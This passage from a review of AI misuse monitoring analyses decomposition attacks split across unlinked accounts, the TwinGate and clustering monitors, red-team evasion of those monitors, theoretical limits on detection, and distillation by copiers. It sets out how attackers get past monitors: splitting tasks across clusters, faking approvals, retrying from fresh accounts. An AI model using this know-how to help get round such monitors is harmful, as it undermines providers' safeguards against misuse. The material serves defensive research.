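| 100 | Stateful | 65.8% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Standard | 55% | 1.47% |
| 100, stricter settings | Stateful | 85.0% | 4.30% |
| 100, stricter settings | Standard | 85.0% | 9.01% |

As innocent traffic grows, the stateful monitor has to refuse a larger share of innocent conversations to catch a similar share of attacks. With 10 innocent conversations per hostile one, it caught up to 87% of attacks while refusing about 3% of innocent conversations. With 100, catching 85% meant refusing 4.3%. Brown and colleagues say the monitor's advantage narrows as innocent traffic grows, but these figures don't show that clearly, since the gap is 6 to 12 percentage points at the lower ratio and 11 at the higher one.

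Detection would be much harder on a real service. If 100 of its million accounts were hostile, it would have about 10,000 innocent accounts for each hostile one, 100 times the highest ratio in the test. Brown and colleagues acknowledge that the defender needs some way to filter the traffic first. Without that filter, even the lowest false positive rate in the table, 1.47%, would be hard to accept, because it would flag 14,700 of every million innocent conversations.

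The monitor also caught attacks sooner. At the stricter settings, the time to detection fell by about 30%, from 37.2 harmful steps to 25.4. Missed attacks count at their full length, so the drop reflects both faster detection and the additional attacks caught. Earlier detection matters because, under standard monitoring, a distributed attack could complete essentially the whole break-in before anything flagged it. The monitor typically caught an attack within a single conversation while the attacker was still gaining access.

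An attack counts as caught once the monitor refuses any of its harmful requests. An attacker refused at step 25 still has the previous 24 answers and may be able to do without the refused piece. The share of attacks caught is therefore higher than the share prevented.

The innocent traffic was also easier to recognize as innocent than much of what a provider would see. The monitor's policy forbade exploit tasks from security competitions and allowed ordinary software work. Professionals who test their clients' systems do work that closely resembles the forbidden tasks, and according to the monitor's own instructions, the policy can block legitimate defensive work. Benign requests that resemble forbidden ones would therefore probably be wrongly flagged much more often than the overall rate suggests.

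### Two months of attacks on the monitor

The six testers who spent two months attacking the monitor found two weaknesses. Related sessions could end up in neighbouring clusters, so suspicion built up too slowly in each. Ambiguous sessions could also stay in a cluster's memory too long and cause the monitor to refuse innocent requests later.

In response, Brown and colleagues changed the monitor to use several related clusters for each request and to pass only the most suspicious distinct sessions to the reviewing model. The first change makes it harder for an attack to escape detection by being split across clusters, but it also gives the reviewing model more conversations from unrelated users, which it could wrongly connect.

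Some testers tried to deceive the reviewing model, for example by faking approvals. The defence caught 528 of 644 such sessions, or 82%. It caught all 29 sessions in which testers split a task within one conversation.

The monitor also helped against ordinary jailbreaks, which surprised the researchers. It flagged a larger share of harmful requests as related activity built up in other sessions, whereas more text in the same conversation helped only up to a point. Testers reused variants under new IDs, and these kept adding evidence to the same cluster. This kind of monitor can therefore help a provider even if attacks that divide one task among accounts turn out to be rare.

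The testers could see cluster assignments and reset the monitor's memory, which a normal attacker couldn't do. Even so, Brown and colleagues don't claim to have solved the problem. A determined attacker can still hide enough evidence to complete part of a task.

### TwinGate and detection without account data

Brown and colleagues' monitor connects sessions with similar content. In *TwinGate*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) tried to connect requests that look different but serve the same harmful goal. They assumed that the service has no reliable information about who sent each request, only a stream of text from everyone.

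TwinGate uses two encoders, models that turn text into embeddings. The first, used without further training, represents the plain meaning of a request. Sun, Li and colleagues trained the second to place pieces of the same harmful task close together, however different their wording or subject. In the ransomware example, it should put the request about folders near the request about encryption.

For each harmful request *i* in a batch of training examples, let *P*(*i*) be the other examples that belong to the same task. If *z* is an embedding and τ is a constant that controls how sharply the training distinguishes near from far, the loss is

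*L*ᵢ = −(1/|*P*(*i*)|) Σₚ log [ exp(*z*ᵢ·*z*ₚ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ᵢ·*z*ⱼ/τ) ],

where *p* runs over *P*(*i*) and *j* over every other example in the batch. Training reduces the loss by moving requests from the same harmful task together and everything else away from them. Innocent requests appear only in the second sum, so they push harmful ones away but never attract one another. When the researchers also pulled innocent requests together, detection became much worse.

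The training examples include the complete harmful request as well as its pieces. Two pieces may be hard to connect directly, but each is somewhat related to the complete request. The researchers left the complete requests out of the test because an attacker would never send them.

When a request arrives, TwinGate first uses the plain-meaning encoder to look for a near-duplicate in its records. If it finds one, it repeats the earlier decision, so that popular innocent questions are not flagged just because many people ask them. Otherwise, it uses the second encoder to find the earlier request with the most similar apparent goal, and blocks the new request if the similarity exceeds a threshold.

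Sun, Li and colleagues built a collection of 3.62 million requests, with about 604,000 standalone innocent questions, 251,000 innocent tasks and 8,700 harmful tasks. The same models divided the harmful and innocent tasks into pieces, so TwinGate couldn't tell them apart by a model's writing style. All the pieces of each task went into the same set, either training or test.

TwinGate blocked at least one piece of 77% of the harmful tasks and wrongly flagged fewer than 0.2% of innocent requests. On average, the first block came at request 2.65, after the attacker had received between one and two answers. When TwinGate had to find three related earlier requests before blocking, it caught only 51% of tasks. A simpler monitor that read a window of recent requests caught a comparable share but wrongly flagged more than 10% of innocent requests.

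In the researchers' own tests, an automated attacker succeeded 99% of the time with no defence and 9% with TwinGate. The rate rose to at most 18% for attackers who had full access to the detector and adapted to it. TwinGate did better than the 77% would suggest because the attacker's failed attempts also went into its memory and made later attempts easier to recognise. Attempts to make TwinGate block innocent users by filling its memory with misleading entries didn't raise the false positive rate.

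The researchers also derive a limit on how many pieces of one task can avoid detection. If *r* is the smallest angle between two embeddings that TwinGate will tolerate, *R* is the angular radius of the region that the task's pieces occupy, and *n* is the number of dimensions of that region, the limit is

(2*R*/*r*)ⁿ.

Training helps by reducing *R*. But even when *R* equals *r* and there are only ten dimensions, the bound allows 1,024 undetected pieces, far more than the roughly four in a typical test task. The experimental results are much better evidence for the method than this bound is.

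A false positive rate of 0.2% per request can be high for a busy customer. If the errors were random, someone who sent 1,000 requests would have an 86% chance of at least one wrongful block. The rate is also a poor guide to what happens to people who innocently ask for the same pieces as an attacker, because the harmful and innocent tasks came from separate collections. TwinGate can refuse one person's question because of what a stranger asked earlier, and it cannot check whether both requests came from the same person.

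### How long the service has to remember

TwinGate handled over 1,700 requests a second on four graphics processors (GPUs), with 99% of decisions taking less than 0.3 seconds. One 40-gigabyte GPU could hold the embeddings of about 6 million requests. At 1,700 requests a second, that is just under an hour of traffic, but an attacker may wait days between questions.

Sun, Li and colleagues make the memory last longer by merging similar entries and discarding those that have gone longest without a match. Detection stayed close to its original quality when the memory could hold only a quarter of the traffic, but declined noticeably at 15% and severely at 10%.

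At 1,700 requests a second, a service would receive 4.4 billion requests a month. If merging worked equally well at that scale, the service would need around 180 such GPUs for each of TwinGate's two databases. A large AI company could afford that. A small company hosting open models probably couldn't, and would have to store requests for less time or use slower storage.

### Why most alarms are false

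If 100 of a service's million accounts are hostile, a detector that catches 80% of them and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest will flag 80 hostile accounts and about 1,000 innocent ones. Only about 7% of the flagged accounts will be hostile.

The general rule is

odds after an alarm = odds before × (detection rate / false positive rate).

Before the alarm, the odds that an account is hostile are about 1 to 10,000. The alarm multiplies them by 0.8/0.001 = 800, which makes them about 8 to 100. The alarm is strong evidence, but the initial odds are so low that it can't justify a ban by itself.

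A second review can raise the share of flagged accounts that are hostile. If it keeps the flag on 90% of the hostile accounts and only 5% of the innocent ones, 72 hostile and 50 innocent accounts remain, so 59% of the flagged accounts are hostile. The review also wrongly clears 8 hostile accounts that the first stage caught, and it can't recover the 20 that the first stage missed.

The provider could make the first stage more sensitive and rely on the review to remove the extra false alarms. If the first stage caught 95% of hostile accounts but flagged 1% of innocent ones, the same review would leave about 86 correct alarms and 500 false ones. The provider would catch 14 more hostile accounts but wrongly identify 450 more innocent customers as hostile. It would also have about 10,000 accounts to review instead of 1,080. If each review took a person 20 minutes, the work would occupy more than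 eighty people for a week instead of nine.

All this assumes that the two stages make unrelated mistakes. If the first stage wrongly flags a security firm because of its questions, a reviewer who reads the same questions will probably find them suspicious too. If the review cleared only half of the innocent accounts, 72 correct alarms and 500 false ones would remain. A language model can do the review much more cheaply than staff, but it may repeat the first stage's errors. Brown and colleagues used the same model for both stages, although they gave it more evidence in the second.

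A review is more useful when it adds a different kind of evidence. If the first stage found accounts with similar requests, the provider can check their payments, network addresses and timing. If it found accounts that shared a card, the provider can check whether their requests serve a common purpose. This would clear most strangers who happen to ask similar questions and most colleagues who share an office. It wouldn't clear a company that openly runs the same tests from several accounts, but the provider could ask that company what it is doing.

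Reviewing accounts in groups also saves work. If the 80 correct alarms belong to one campaign, a reviewer can examine them as one case, and a payment record that connects them may lead to some of the 20 accounts the detector missed. But a mistake about a group is worse, because it can cut off a whole class or department.

The provider's response should depend on how much doubt remains. When 41% of the confirmed accounts are still innocent, a request for verification or a temporary limit is much easier to justify than a permanent ban. But if someone needs only one more answer, the provider may only have time to refuse the request.

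### The privacy cost of reading across users

A provider can match payment cards across accounts without reading anyone's conversations. But to find requests with a common purpose, it has to examine everyone's requests, keep some record of them, and compare them across users, almost all of whom will be innocent.

The two monitors keep different records. Brown and colleagues' system stores text from suspicious sessions and may pass several unrelated users' conversations to its reviewing model to assess one request. TwinGate stores embeddings and decisions for everyone's requests. Embeddings aren't readable text, but they are still sensitive because detection depends on them representing what the text was about. Sun, Li and colleagues accept that keeping this history indefinitely would violate privacy principles.

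Storing only suspicious sessions exposes fewer people, but it discards requests that seemed innocent, which are the ones a careful attacker tries to send. A provider can also protect privacy by limiting comparisons to a few dangerous subjects, deleting records after a fixed period, and letting staff read conversations only after an automated review has found strong evidence. Limiting the subjects seems the most valuable, because it leaves most people's conversations out of the comparison. It would do little against copiers, who mostly want coding and general reasoning, but their volume of activity gives the provider more account data to work with.

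Comparing requests across users also makes refusals harder to explain. The monitor may block a customer's request because of a stranger's earlier question, which the provider can't show the customer without exposing the stranger. An appeal would have to go to someone who can read both conversations.

Some customers, such as hospitals and law firms, may insist that the provider delete their requests immediately. The provider then can't compare those requests with later ones, and it would be equally unable to compare the requests of a coalition that obtained the same terms.

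## What monitoring cannot achieve when accounts cannot be linked

A provider can't see what happens to its answers, even if it keeps every request and compares them all. In the August 2026 preprint that introduced the 91 test tasks, Sun and colleagues worked out the best any monitor could do under this limitation, then measured how ten policies performed.

### Identical traffic, different outcomes

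The proof starts from the earlier example of three unlinked accounts, which belong either to one person who combines the answers or to three strangers. The same monitor runs on both versions, with the same random numbers if it makes random choices. The first request is identical in both, so the monitor makes the same decision. Its records are then identical when the second request arrives, so it makes the same decision again, and so on to the last request. If it releases all three answers, an attack succeeds only in the version where one person holds all three accounts.

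The same reasoning applies to anything the provider computes from the traffic, including draft answers, embeddings, the model's internal activity and the output of a better classifier. Checking answers can still help if the provider removes a dangerous detail, but an unrelated user who asked for the same thing loses that detail too.

Sun and colleagues considered an ideal monitor with unlimited memory and computing power. It also has exact information about which accounts the service can link and which piece each request would supply. No real monitor working from the same traffic can do better, because the ideal one could always make the same decisions without using its extra information.

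### The price of stopping a single attempt

Suppose the attacker asks once for each piece and gives up after a refusal. Each request sits among matched benign requests for the same piece, and nothing visible reveals which one is the attacker's. The lowest attack success rate that the ideal monitor can guarantee for every protected task is then

minimum attack success = max(0, 1 − *B*/*D*).

*B* is the average number of matched benign requests that the provider is willing to refuse per attack campaign. Each task has a piece that innocent users request least often, and *D* is the sum, over all the tasks, of the number of times they request that piece.

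For example, suppose there is one task with three pieces, and innocent users send 10, 20 and 40 requests for them, so *D* is 10. Refusing every request for the least popular piece stops the attack but also blocks 10 innocent requests. If the provider is willing to block only 5 innocent requests on average, it can do no better than apply the rule half the time, and the attack then succeeds half the time.

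No rule can do better than this. If the attacker's request is indistinguishable from *c* innocent ones, a rule that blocks it with probability *p* also blocks each innocent one with probability *p*, so it refuses *cp* innocent requests on average. Since the smallest *c* in the example is 10, stopping the task with probability *r* means refusing at least 10*r* innocent requests on average. Adding up these refusals over all the tasks gives *B* ≥ *D*(1 − *q*), where *q* is the highest attack success rate the provider tolerates, and rearranging gives the formula.

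The provider can reach this limit by making one secret random choice for the whole campaign. With probability *B*/*D*, it refuses everyone who asks for the piece of each task that is least disruptive to refuse. Otherwise, it refuses nobody. Making a separate random choice for each task would protect each task just as well, but an attacker with several aims would be more likely to achieve at least one.

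In the researchers' data, *D* is 1,998 out of 11,393 matched benign requests, so full protection means refusing 17.5% of them. If the provider refuses only 1%, or about 114 requests, attack success can't fall below 94%. A provider that wants to reduce average attack success across tasks can do somewhat better by first protecting the tasks that require the fewest refusals, and could stop a quarter of the tasks by refusing 2.2% of the benign requests. Tasks that share pieces also take fewer refusals to protect, because one refusal can obstruct several tasks. When the researchers merged pieces until 80% were shared, full protection required refusing 13.4% of the benign requests.

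### Regular customers and newcomers

The 17.5% figure assumes that innocent users are as unfamiliar to the service as the attacker. If requests for each piece instead keep coming from the same recognisable group of accounts, such as a security firm that needs similar code every week, the provider can refuse the first request for a chosen piece from any group it hasn't seen before, then allow that group's later requests. The firm loses one request, while an attacker who uses a new account and tries only once does not get the piece.

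With this arrangement, full protection requires refusing about 0.8% of the same 11,393 requests, or roughly one refusal for each of the 91 tasks. If every innocent job comes from a new account, the same protection requires refusing 17.5%. The requests are worded identically in both cases.

Real services presumably fall in between. Sun and colleagues generated 800 random ways of assigning the innocent requests to accounts. With 1% of matched requests refused, median attack success under the newcomer rule was 80%, and the middle 90% of cases ran from 36% to 91%. Public data doesn't show where a real service would fall in that range.

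### When the attacker can try again

The newcomer rule fails once the attacker can retry, because the second request can come from an account the service has already seen. A rule that treats the attacker and matched innocent users alike can then stop the attacker only by refusing every attempt by both.

Let *R* be the number of attempts that everyone may make for one piece, and *b* the share of all matched benign requests, including retries, that the provider refuses. Let *d* be the share of innocent jobs that the cheapest full defence would obstruct. The formula becomes

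minimum attack success = max( 0, 1 − *b* / (*d*(*R* − (*R* − 1)*b*)) ).

It comes from counting requests. If the defence is in force with probability *x*, then on average a share *dx* of innocent jobs run into it, and each of these sends *R* requests that the provider refuses. Every other job needs only one request. The benign denial rate is therefore

*b* = *Rdx* / (1 + (*R* − 1)*dx*).

Solving for *x* and subtracting the result from 1 gives the formula. With *b* at 1%, it produces these rates:

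| Attempts per piece | Regular innocent users (*d* = 0.008) | New innocent users (*d* = 0.175) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 94% |
| 2 | 37% | 97% |
| 16 | 92% | 99.6% |

The rise in the middle column depends partly on how the provider counts refusals. An innocent user whom it turns away sixteen times counts sixteen times in *b*. Sun and colleagues also give a version that counts a job once, and only if every attempt fails. If *f* is the share of innocent jobs that end this way, then

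minimum attack success = max(0, 1 − *f*/*d*),

and the number of retries no longer matters. On this measure, a provider with *d* = 0.008 could stop every attack by permanently denying an answer to 0.8% of matched innocent jobs. Retries make protection far more expensive in refused requests, but they don't increase the number of innocent jobs that must go unanswered.

### What an attacker learns from refusals

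Retries also compound across the pieces of a task. If piece *i* passes with probability *r*ᵢ on each independent attempt, the chance of obtaining them all is

∏ᵢ [1 − (1 − *r*ᵢ)^*R*].

If a task is split into four pieces that each pass half the time, one attempt at each piece gets all four through 6% of the time, and five attempts at each get all four through 88% of the time. More attempts push the success rate toward 100% unless the provider always refuses at least one piece, which means refusing it to matched innocent users as well.

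In a simulation with 3,072 settings, Sun and colleagues gave an attacker a standard learning algorithm that saw only whether its own requests passed or failed. The attacker's median success rate was 99.4%, compared with 47.2% for an attacker who never changed approach. An attacker who knew the true pass rates from the start did only slightly better, at 99.8%.

The simulation assumed that the monitor was in the same state for every attempt. A monitor that retains information from failed attempts may become harder to pass, as TwinGate did in its developers' tests, so the 99.4% figure doesn't apply directly to systems that accumulate evidence during an attack.

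### Ten policies on the same tasks

The tasks came from 500 artificial programming jobs with unauthorised aims, which the researchers ran only in an isolated test environment. Automated tests checked each piece of code and the finished result, so fluent but broken answers didn't count. Models rewrote the attacker's requests to fit innocent settings, with different languages, organisations and styles. The researchers kept a rewrite only if the answer to it passed the original request's tests.

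They then rotated the roles, so that a request might belong to the attacker in one run and to an innocent user in the next, while everything the monitor could see stayed the same. They also added 1.5 million unrelated requests, mostly from real chat logs.

A policy counted as usable only if it refused at most 1% of matched benign requests and at most 0.5% of unrelated ones. The researchers set each policy's thresholds on separate tasks, then kept them fixed while testing on 21 tasks similar to those used in development and 23 from families not used in development. The table shows the results when the attacker had one attempt per piece.

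| Policy | Attack success, similar tasks | Matched requests refused | Attack success, unseen families | Matched requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Classifier based on word patterns | 94.6% | 1.3% | 100% | 0% |
| Granite Guardian, a safety classifier | 100% | 0% | 99.0% | 0.3% |
| TwinGate | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Clustering, adapted from Brown and colleagues | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
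| Judge with a running summary | 97.6% | 0.6% | 2.5% | 64.7% |
| Judge with descriptions of protected tasks | 94.4% | 1.4% | 48.6% | 19.0% |
| Judge with neutral records of what requests supply | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Matching against a list of known pieces | 93.9% | 1.4% | 83.5% | 4.6% |
| Exact record of every piece released | 0% | 22.3% | 0% | 25.5% |

The best usable policy stopped fewer than 3% of attacks on the similar tasks, and no usable policy stopped more than 1% on the unseen families. In a further test on those families, with the largest number of matched requests and retries allowed, the usable policies stopped no attacks once the attacker had a second attempt.

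Poorly chosen thresholds explain only part of this. Even when the researchers chose thresholds with hindsight on the unseen families, the lowest attack success rate was 96.3% at 1% denial and 60.3% at 10%. Reducing attack success to zero required refusing 65.4% of matched benign requests. Across 1,381 threshold settings, the policies typically blocked the attacker's requests only 1.03 times as often as matched benign ones.

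The policy in the last row of the table had perfect information about which piece each request supplied, which no deployed monitor has. With one record for the whole service, it stopped every attack but refused more than a fifth of matched requests. With a separate record for each linkable group, it refused no matched requests but stopped no attacks by an attacker using new accounts. A reference policy that was also given the identity of whoever received the answers stopped every attack without refusing any innocent request. Better recognition of content can't make up for not knowing who combines the answers.

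### Weaknesses in the tests of real monitors

The other rows are weaker evidence. The four policies that used a language model as a judge all used the same small model, which read only the first 400 characters of each request. A typical matched request was more than 6,000 characters long and opened with background text. In 2,488 of the 2,491 matched requests in the test on similar tasks, the judge's excerpt ended before the question began. A monitor with a stronger model that read whole requests might have recognised many more of the pieces, but the exact record shows that attribution would still have been a problem.

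TwinGate, whose lead author also led this study, failed at first for a similar reason. The adapted version kept the released software's limit of 64 tokens, but a typical test request had at least 1,300, so it processed less than 5% of the request. The researchers then raised the limit to 512 tokens, removed the shared opening text and corrected the search for similar requests. On a measure where 0.5 is no better than guessing, TwinGate's score for telling requests for a piece from unrelated ones rose from 0.47 to 0.78. Its score for telling the original attack requests from matched benign ones was 0.50.

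The repaired version still blocked nothing at settings that met both caps, because almost every request scored at least 0.999 for similarity to an earlier one. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) explains that this leaves no useful threshold, because if some share of innocent records has the highest possible score, any threshold that flags anything must also flag at least that share of innocent records. At settings that met only the 1% cap on matched requests, the adapted TwinGate refused 43–63% of ordinary traffic.

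Sun, Li and colleagues reported a 77% detection rate for TwinGate, which they had trained on pieces of harmful questions from safety test sets. Sun and colleagues applied it to long programming jobs without retraining it. Its failure there doesn't invalidate the original result, but it shows that the result doesn't automatically carry over to different requests and a stricter test.

### How far the limit applies

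The argument about identical traffic holds for any service, but real attackers and innocent users may not produce identical traffic. Because the researchers rotated the roles, nothing in the requests could identify the attacker, so the experiment couldn't have found a monitor that recognises attackers by how they ask. After they removed the shared opening text, every score they tested was close to chance at separating the original attack requests from the benign versions. Models wrote both kinds of request, though, and a real attacker might reveal more through wording or timing.

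The percentages also depend on how the researchers built the benign traffic. They included a task only if they had at least ten benign versions of every piece. The number of versions reflects how many rewrites passed the tests, not how many people want such code. The 17.5% figure is therefore specific to this collection, and protecting a task that depends on a piece few innocent people need could disrupt benign use much less.

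The burden on innocent users looks smaller if a provider considers only its overall false positive rate. In one replay, matched requests made up 0.061% of innocent traffic. At that share, the exact record would stop every attack while refusing 0.0155% of all innocent requests. This is still about a quarter of the innocent requests that match. But because so few match, refusing them might be acceptable for an exceptionally dangerous piece, especially if its legitimate users can apply for verified access.

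In the model, the attacker can also use as many new, unlinkable identities as they like. This is reasonable for a task that needs four or five accounts, but much less so for a campaign that needs thousands. The evidence comes from one preprint that used synthetic cyber tasks and treated DeepSeek's models, as they stood on 30 July 2026, as the protected service. The researchers warn against applying the figures to other models or subjects.

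### Why other monitors did better

The more encouraging results come from tests that gave the monitor usable clues. Some monitors receive the whole conversation in which an attacker assembles the pieces, so the related requests are already grouped together. Monitors that compare activity across accounts rely on other clues, and their tests used innocent traffic that was easier to tell apart from the attack.

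| Study | Clue that connects the accounts | Innocent traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Brown and colleagues | Similar content in suspicious sessions | Ordinary coding and web tasks |
| Sun, Li and colleagues | Learned signs of a common harmful goal | Questions and tasks from separate collections |
| Khilar | Unusual subjects that several accounts share | Real chat messages |
| Sun and colleagues | None that reveals who combines the answers | Requests for the same pieces as the attacker's |

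Brown and colleagues' results don't contradict the limit, because their attacks left related traces in several sessions and they didn't test the monitor on innocent users who needed the same fragments. A provider can therefore expect such a monitor to catch careless or repetitive attackers, but not to distinguish a careful attacker from innocent users with the same needs.

Khilar found a similar limit for copying. Suppose a harmless group that behaves exactly like the copiers appears in a given week with probability π. If a monitor may raise false alarms in at most a share α of weeks, it can catch the copiers in at most a share α/π of weeks. If α is 1% and such a group appears one week in five, that limit is 5%.

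Copiers usually differ from ordinary groups. Khilar's monitors caught simple campaigns in 86–100% of previously unused weeks, with false alarms in about 2%. But the 50 copying accounts made up 14–50% of the accounts the monitors examined. When copying accounts made up 2.5% or less, no detector was both sensitive and reliable enough to use.

Monitoring can still make copying less productive. In Khilar's tests with a small student model, campaigns that escaped every detector improved the student at most 42% as much as an easily detected campaign did. The copier had to use some queries to blend in or ask less valuable questions. A company that relays real customers' requests may not have to do either, because its traffic is already natural.

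### Evidence and costs that change the result

A provider can get around the limit by obtaining information that the requests don't contain, by making new identities or retries expensive, or by controlling what users can do with the answers. Sun and colleagues mention reliable account links, payment, reputation, rate limits, privacy-preserving credentials and evidence of where answers go. Identity checks can provide some of this evidence, although a rented identity hides the person who receives the answers.

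Account links can be useful even if they don't cover every attacker. In Khilar's tests, a provider that already knew 30% of a campaign's accounts could find 96–100% of the campaign's accounts by looking for similar behaviour, though this assumed favourable thresholds and a known campaign size. Against assembling attacks, recognising regular innocent users can be just as valuable, because it reduced the burden of the newcomer rule from 17.5% to 0.8%. The provider would still have to limit retries to keep that advantage.

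*STAR* (2026) describes an anonymous rate limit that allows each registered user *K* uses in a fixed period, so an attacker with *N* registrations gets at most *KN* uses. Like the anonymous tokens described earlier, this limits total volume, but it can't directly limit retries of the same piece, because the service can't link refusals to the same person. A cap low enough to prevent retries would also prevent most ordinary work.

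*Clear Human Web* (2026) proposes tokens that, like personhood credentials, limit how many identities each person can hold. The weak point is the issuer, which could approve people without checking them or exceed the limit. Every site that trusts the issuer would then admit the extra identities until the issuer's key was removed from the approved list.

For AI agents, the provider or a customer's employer can limit actions as well as answers. *AGATE* (2026) checks the source of the material an agent uses and what the user has permission to do with it. A company could restrict which tools an employee's agent may use, however the employee divides the task. The protection is weaker when the user also sets the permissions, and the experiments don't prove that AGATE will give the same verdict however a task is divided.

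Restricted tools and isolated environments help most when the attacker has to combine the model's answers inside a system the provider controls, because the provider can then check the finished result or prevent it from running. An attacker who can copy the answers and assemble them on another computer avoids that check.

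## Who can see the activity and who can stop it

When a developer can't tell from its own traffic who is combining the answers, another company may have the missing evidence. A cloud platform may have the customer's billing records, an aggregator may know which of its users sent a request, and a rival developer may be receiving the same questions from the same people. But these companies don't always have a reason to act on the evidence, and some have promised their customers not to share it.

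### What each party sees

| Party | What it sees | What it can do, and how fast | What it gains or loses by acting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Requests, accounts, payments and addresses on its own interface; often little when another company sells the model | Refuse a request at once, ban accounts within hours, patch safeguards for everyone | Protects its investment; loses sales and annoys customers it flags by mistake |
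| Cloud platform | The same evidence for the models it hosts, plus the customer's other cloud use | Refuse or suspend just as fast | Pleases its partners; risks breaking its privacy promises |
| Aggregator | Its users' identities, and their requests to many companies' models | Cut off a user at once, or tell the developer who is asking | Loses fees; may protect its own access to the models |
| Host of open models | Requests and accounts on its own machines | Refuse or ban at once, but the user can run the model elsewhere | Loses a customer; gains little except reputation |
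| Payment and identity firms | Cards or documents used at many companies, but no requests | Decline a payment at once, or report a reused document | Avoid fraud losses; lose business when they are wrong |
| Network providers | Addresses, volume and timing, but not encrypted requests | Block an address within minutes, until the operator moves | Gain little; cut off strangers who share the address |
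| Governments | What companies report, plus intelligence and records they can demand | Warn, sanction or prosecute, over months or years | Protect security and domestic industry; risk retaliation and overreach |

Developers have the strongest reason to stop others from copying their models. As CNAS points out, helping a competitor costs them more than they earn from the copier's fees. They have less commercial incentive to stop someone from assembling a harmful result from several answers, because they lose no trade secrets or market share.

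When someone uses Claude through Amazon's Bedrock service, the request goes to Amazon, not Anthropic, and Amazon guarantees that it won't share prompts or answers with the developer. Amazon could look for copying itself, but it has less at stake than Anthropic. The large cloud companies also offer open models from DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot, so they would still have something to sell if Moonshot's Kimi overtook Claude. Google has more reason to act because it also has Gemini to protect. CNAS adds that contracts can leave it unclear whether the cloud company or the developer is responsible for stopping a campaign.

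Aggregators can connect requests that reach different companies, but they pass those requests on under their own credentials and may spread them over several hosts. If three hosts each investigate any template that arrives from 100 accounts, and a campaign's 240 accounts are divided evenly among them, each host would see only 80. The aggregator could see all 240, but it earns money by passing on requests and has no obligation to report them. OpenRouter, one of the best-known aggregators, has an optional setting that limits users to models whose owners permit distillation, but only honest users will turn it on.

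Some people run free routing software on their own computers, so no outside company has the records that connect the activity. Proxy networks may have such records, but their customers pay them to hide who is sending the requests.

Payment and identity-checking firms can link accounts at different AI developers without reading anyone's conversations. A firm that checks documents for several developers could notice the same passport at all of them, if its contracts allow the comparison. It couldn't tell from the match whether the person was copying a model or just using several.

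Network providers can see that a rented server sends steady traffic to three AI services. However, CNAS considers targeted blocking impractical, because the same infrastructure carries ordinary business traffic and the operators replace blocked servers faster than anyone can update blocklists.

Governments can demand records, follow money across borders and arrest people, but they depend on the companies for detailed evidence. They are also much slower than the companies. Anthropic has banned some accounts less than two hours after a campaign began, while the joint advisory came out almost seven months after the companies made their accusations in February 2026.

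### Who is best placed against each use

Developers are best placed to stop copying through their own interfaces, and cloud providers have to do the same for the models they host. When a campaign moves among several companies, those companies need to share evidence. Government action is slow, but it is more useful against copying than against the other uses of pooled querying, because a copying campaign runs for months and needs staff, money and computing power. The company behind it also usually wants to sell the resulting model under its own name, which makes it easier to investigate and sanction.

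The developer is by far the best placed to act against probing, because it knows what its safeguards blocked and can patch them for every account. The patch has to reach every cloud that sells the model, or a prober can keep probing through the clouds that lack it. Governments and payment firms can do little at this stage, when the person may have obtained nothing harmful and may be a researcher.

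Nobody in the serving layer is well placed to detect or stop a careful attacker who assembles a harmful result from a few answers. A company that hosts the attacker's lead AI agent may see the whole plan. Otherwise, the developer can only restrict access to the scarcest pieces of information. Others outside the serving layer may have a better chance, because the harm is easier to recognise when it reaches them. The owner of a computer network can detect a break-in, and a company that makes DNA to order can screen the sequence and check the buyer, however innocent the earlier questions looked.

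The police may also come across a suspect for reasons unrelated to the model, then request that person's prompts from the AI company. This works only if someone kept a record of them.

### Where the evidence goes missing

Some business customers have agreements under which the provider retains none of their requests, so a stateful monitor has no past requests to compare and investigators cannot read them later. The provider can still keep records of payment, volume and timing, but these help much more against a copying campaign than against someone who needs only a few answers.

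When a developer sells a model through a cloud provider, the provider can run the developer's safety classifiers on its own machines without showing the developer anyone's conversations. Comparing accounts across companies is harder. A coalition with one account each at Anthropic, Amazon and Google looks like three separate customers, and each company may find too little to justify an investigation.

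Aggregators could close part of this gap without revealing their users' names by labelling each request with a code for the user who sent it, much as Anthropic already lets resellers do. If every developer received the same code for a user, they could match that user's activity across companies. This would help them find a campaign split between developers, but it would also let them build much fuller histories of innocent people. Giving each developer a different code for the same user would protect privacy better, but it would hide that a campaign was split. A reasonable compromise would be to use different codes normally and have the aggregator match them only when a developer presents evidence of a campaign.

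Hosts can monitor their customers, but they can't see all use of an open model, because anyone with suitable hardware can download it and run it without a host. Open models also weaken defences against copying. CNAS points out that once one Chinese developer has copied an American model's abilities, others can distil them from that developer's model without using the American company's service.

In November 2026 two Republican committee chairmen in the US House, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, urged a ban on Chinese models in federal systems and high-risk critical infrastructure, according to Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*. Such a ban might protect those systems and infrastructure from flaws in the models, but it wouldn't prevent an attacker from downloading one.

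### What companies share with one another

In their September advisory, the NSA, CISA and FBI recommend that American AI companies take three immediate steps:

- Detect and block suspicious prompts, accounts, networks and behaviour.
- Subtly alter the answers to suspected copiers, so that the copiers gain less from them.
- Share intelligence, matching activity across model developers, cloud platforms and aggregators.

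A developer can watch its own traffic and change its models' answers, but it needs other companies' help to match activity across them. The advisory is nonbinding, so it doesn't require an aggregator to hand over its records. It also doesn't protect a cloud company that breaks a privacy promise by sharing records.

Developers already exchange some technical indicators directly. The Frontier Model Forum, their industry association, had also begun helping its members share information by June 2026, according to CNAS. xAI wasn't a member then. CNAS wanted the forum to include aggregators such as OpenRouter, at least in its work on distillation.

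CNAS suggests that companies share hashes of suspicious prompts in a common database. A hash function turns a text into a short string of characters, and the same text always gives the same string. If two companies posted the same hash, they would know they had both received the same prompt, without showing each other its text. Technology companies have used a similar system for years to find copies of terrorist material, through the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism.

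Ordinary hashing works best against campaigns that repeat prompts exactly, because changing one word produces a completely different string. To match prompts that vary, members would have to hash the fixed part of a template or use a hash that gives similar texts similar strings, which reveals more about their content. Short prompts can also be recovered from their hashes, because anyone with access to the database can guess a prompt, hash it and look for a match.

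The method should work against campaigns that send thousands of variations on a template. It would do little against a company that relays its real customers' questions. Using it against decomposition attacks would be harmful, because the hash of an attacker's fragment may also match the requests of innocent people who need the same thing.

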